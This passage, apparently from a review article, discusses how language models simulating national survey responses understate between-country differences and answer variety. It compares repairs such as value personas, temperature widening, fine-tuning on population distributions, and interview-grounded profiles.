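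For most combinations of model and place, these value personas brought the average closer to the real one than a country's name or a demographic profile did, with the largest gains for countries such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the personas made only a modest difference. In Argyle and colleagues' formula, P(B), the true mix of people, came from the survey, and P(V | B) came from the models. Part of the error in national averages therefore seems to come from models misestimating how common each outlook is in a country.

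Another apparent cause is that the models infer a whole type of person from one view, which would exaggerate the differences between profiles. Personas did worse when a sentence only expressed an answer than when it also guarded against reading too much into it, for example by making clear that somebody who opposes homosexuality need not be conservative in general.

The answers still varied much less than real ones, so Abels and colleagues widened them with

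new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

where p is the model's probability for an option and r is the option's number. A temperature T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β tilts them until the average returns to its old value. Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 4 probabilities of 1%, 10%, 85% and 4%, for an average of 2.92 and a standard deviation of 0.42. A temperature of 3 alone raises the standard deviation to 0.88 but moves the average to 2.72. With the tilt, the average stays at 2.92 and the standard deviation is 0.83.

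This second step keeps every average fixed, so it can't change the gap ratio or pattern accuracy, and their staying the same is not evidence about causes. The repair did, however, bring variety much closer to the human level on questions that weren't used to choose T. The narrowing must therefore be fairly regular from one question to the next, as sharpening would be.

### Training on what whole populations answered

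Ziaei's preference training on individual people's answers made simulated countries even more uniform. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same survey but trained seven open models to match each country's whole distribution of answers. Their data covered 46 countries and 150 questions, and they tested the models on countries and questions left out of the training.

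The chat version of Llama 3 8B rose from 0.61 to 0.82 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The base version started higher, at 0.77, but finished at 0.81. Post-training had evidently not destroyed anything the chat version needed for this task.

National differences did not recover in the same way. With or without the training, the models' answer distributions differed less between countries than the real ones did. A control experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests this is because the model had mostly learned how people anywhere spread their answers over the options. When they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, the trained chat version still scored 0.79, so about four-fifths of its improvement (0.17 of 0.21) did not depend on naming the right country.

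Predictions of group differences improved more clearly in the United States. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 22 groups' answers to 3,229 questions. This reduced the distance between predicted and real distributions of answers by 32–46% on new topics and 39–42% on a different survey. After training, a prediction for one level of education fitted people at nearby levels better than people at distant ones, as real answers do, even though four of the six levels were absent from the training data. The same model without this training showed no such pattern.

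Training on very little data can restore variety to a model's answers. Steven Wang and colleagues used a game in which 929 Americans played robbers choosing between two beaches. The players estimated where a queen had put new security measures, then decided whether and where to attack. They gave 340 different sets of estimates, but GPT-4.1 gave only 19 when it simulated them. After training on data from about 30 players who had all seen the same version of the game, the model gave 374.

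Yet this model, the most varied of all, reproduced none of the 13 statistically significant effects in the human data. Another, trained on players from four versions of the game, gave only 278 sets of estimates but reproduced ten of the effects. Most of these effects are links between beliefs and choices, not gaps between groups, but the results still show that a model can regain variety without reproducing the structure of real answers.

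### Training in a national difference

Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, tried to repair the differences between countries directly. They used a survey that scores countries on six preferences, including trust, patience and willingness to take risks. For each of 16 countries, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of replies. The more trusting reply counted as better if the country's trust score was above zero, and the less trusting one if it was below. They treated the other five preferences the same way, then asked the trained models questions from the World Values Survey without naming the country.

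The copies' answers on trust had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the original trust scores, compared with −0.07 for an ordinary prompt that named the country. A model trained on a national difference can therefore carry it over to new questions. But the correlation with real people's answers was only 0.32, with a margin of error from −0.22 to 0.77. The original scores' correlation with those answers was only slightly higher (0.39), so part of the problem may be that the two surveys measure different things.

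This method could easily produce caricature. Because only the sign of each score matters, a country just above zero gets the same training as one far above it. The United States is above zero on all six preferences and Mexico is below zero on all six, so their training examples are exact opposites. The training also did not bring the distributions closer to the real ones. They were 0.49 away after training, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model when it was given the country's name, although the two runs may not have used identical versions of the model.

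### Two hours of conversation

A short profile leaves out most of what makes a person an individual. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Claude Opus 5.5 then simulated each person from either demographic facts alone or the interview plus survey answers, excluding answers to the questions the model had to predict.

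The model matched 60.4% of people's answers on the General Social Survey when given demographic facts and 72.8% when given the fuller material. People who repeated the survey two weeks later matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. With the fuller material, the spread ratio for the whole sample rose from 0.70 to 0.87, and the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among real people.

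These figures also give a rough gap ratio for ideology. Multiplying an attitude's correlation with ideology by its spread shows how far opinion shifts between left and right. With demographic facts, this is 0.57 × 0.70 = 0.40, about 1.5 times the human figure of 0.26. With the fuller material, it is 0.38 × 0.87 = 0.33, about 1.3 times the human figure. The fuller material also raised the spread ratio among people with the same ideology from about 0.6 to 0.8. These estimates use averages over many questions and assume that ideology varies equally in the real and simulated samples.

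Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers. Across the eight distortions they measured, training removed a median of 69% with interviews and surveys, but only 28% with demographic facts alone. The extra information about each person therefore mattered more than the training.

### One cause or two?

The table shows what each repair did to the three measures. Only a few of the studies measured any of them directly.

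| Repair | Gap ratio | Spread ratio | Pattern accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages (Ziaei) | not measured | 0.61 to 1.34 | not measured |
| Value personas (Abels and colleagues) | not measured | higher, still well below 1 | not measured |
| Widening with fixed averages (Abels and colleagues) | cannot change | much closer to 1 | cannot change |
| Training on national distributions (Cao and colleagues) | not measured, but countries still too similar | not measured | not measured |
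| Training on American groups (Suh and colleagues) | not measured | not measured | better for education levels |
| Training on 30 people (Steven Wang and colleagues) | not measured | not measured, but far more varied | not measured |
| Anchors from national scores (Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues) | not measured | not measured | 0.32 on trust, very uncertain |
| Interviews and surveys (Park and colleagues) | about 1.5 to 1.3, for ideology | 0.70 to 0.87 | not measured |

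In the interview study, information about the individual reduced both errors together, which suggests a shared cause. When a model has little information about a person beyond their politics and a few other facts, it relies on those facts too heavily. It then exaggerates the differences between political groups and understates the differences within them.

A model that lacks information about countries can make them too similar without flattening any of them. Suppose 70% of people say yes in one country and 30% in another, and the model can't distinguish the two countries. If its training rewards accurate distributions, its best prediction is 50% for both. The spread within each country is then about right (w is 1.09), but the gap between them is gone. This fits Cao and colleagues' results, where the distributions improved far more than the differences between countries did.

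More generally, a model that makes the best use of imperfect information should understate differences. If each estimate is the best guess in terms of squared error, the real average equals the estimate plus an error unrelated to it. The covariance between estimates and real averages is then the variance of the estimates, so

r = variance of estimates ÷ (SD of estimates × SD of real averages) = SD of estimates ÷ SD of real averages = b

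where SD is the standard deviation. The ideal gap ratio for such a model is its pattern accuracy, not 1.

By this standard, the models in earlier studies made opposite mistakes. In Wang's European study, Qwen had a correlation of 0.52 and a gap ratio of 0.22 when it was given only the country and basic facts, so it understated even the differences it could rank. In the study of everyday norms, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and a gap ratio of 0.49, so its national differences were about half their real size but still larger than such a low correlation justified. The comparison is rough because these are typical values over many questions. Still, scaling up GPT-5's differences until the gap ratio reached 1 would mostly enlarge its mistakes.

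Other repairs also change one measure without changing the others. In the norms study, local-language prompts widened the gaps without placing them much more accurately. In the European study, verbal labels on the ends of the scales corrected reversed rankings.

### Does the model know the culture?

A critic could object that these repairs supply the cultural knowledge they are supposed to reveal in the model. If a researcher gives a model survey answers from Ghana and its output then resembles Ghanaian views, the resemblance may come from the survey answers rather than from what the model had already learned.

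The value personas are open to this objection. Abels and colleagues tested the personas on new questions, but always built them from people in the country concerned and compared them only with other prompts. A simple regression from the ten known answers to the new ones might do equally well, and its only information about Ghana would come from the survey.

Park and colleagues included such a comparison. A standard statistical method (gradient-boosted decision trees) predicted 72.6% of answers from demographic facts and other survey answers, practically the same as Claude's 72.8%. But the trees, unlike Claude, were trained on other participants' answers to the very question they had to predict. The interviews stated the answer to only about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten, so Claude was not simply looking the answers up. It had therefore learned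 a good deal about how Americans' views fit together, but the study cannot show whether it had learned as much about Nigerians' views.

The best test uses countries and questions that were both left out of training. In Cao and colleagues' study, the training data contained no African country. For the base version of Llama 3 on new questions about Africa, naming the right country instead of a random one raised the score by 0.002 before training and by 0.022 afterwards. Averaged over all the tests, naming the right country helped more after training in each of the seven models, with gains of 0.015 to 0.037. Survey data from other countries apparently helped the models use something they had already learned about the countries left out. Predicting from the most similar training examples generally worked less well, which also suggests that the models were not just copying the survey.

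These gains are real but small, and it is unclear how far they extend. The trained models also did better on a Pew Research Center survey they had not seen, including for countries left out of the training. But *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that training on one topic helps with another only if the two are related, as politics and trust in institutions are, and that it can damage other abilities, such as creative writing.

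None of these studies reports a gap ratio for countries left out of the training, but one could be calculated from Cao and colleagues' predictions for African countries. If the ratio were close to the correlation between predicted and real averages, the remaining shortfall would reflect the model's lack of information about those countries. If it were much lower, the model would still be understating differences between countries that it can already rank.
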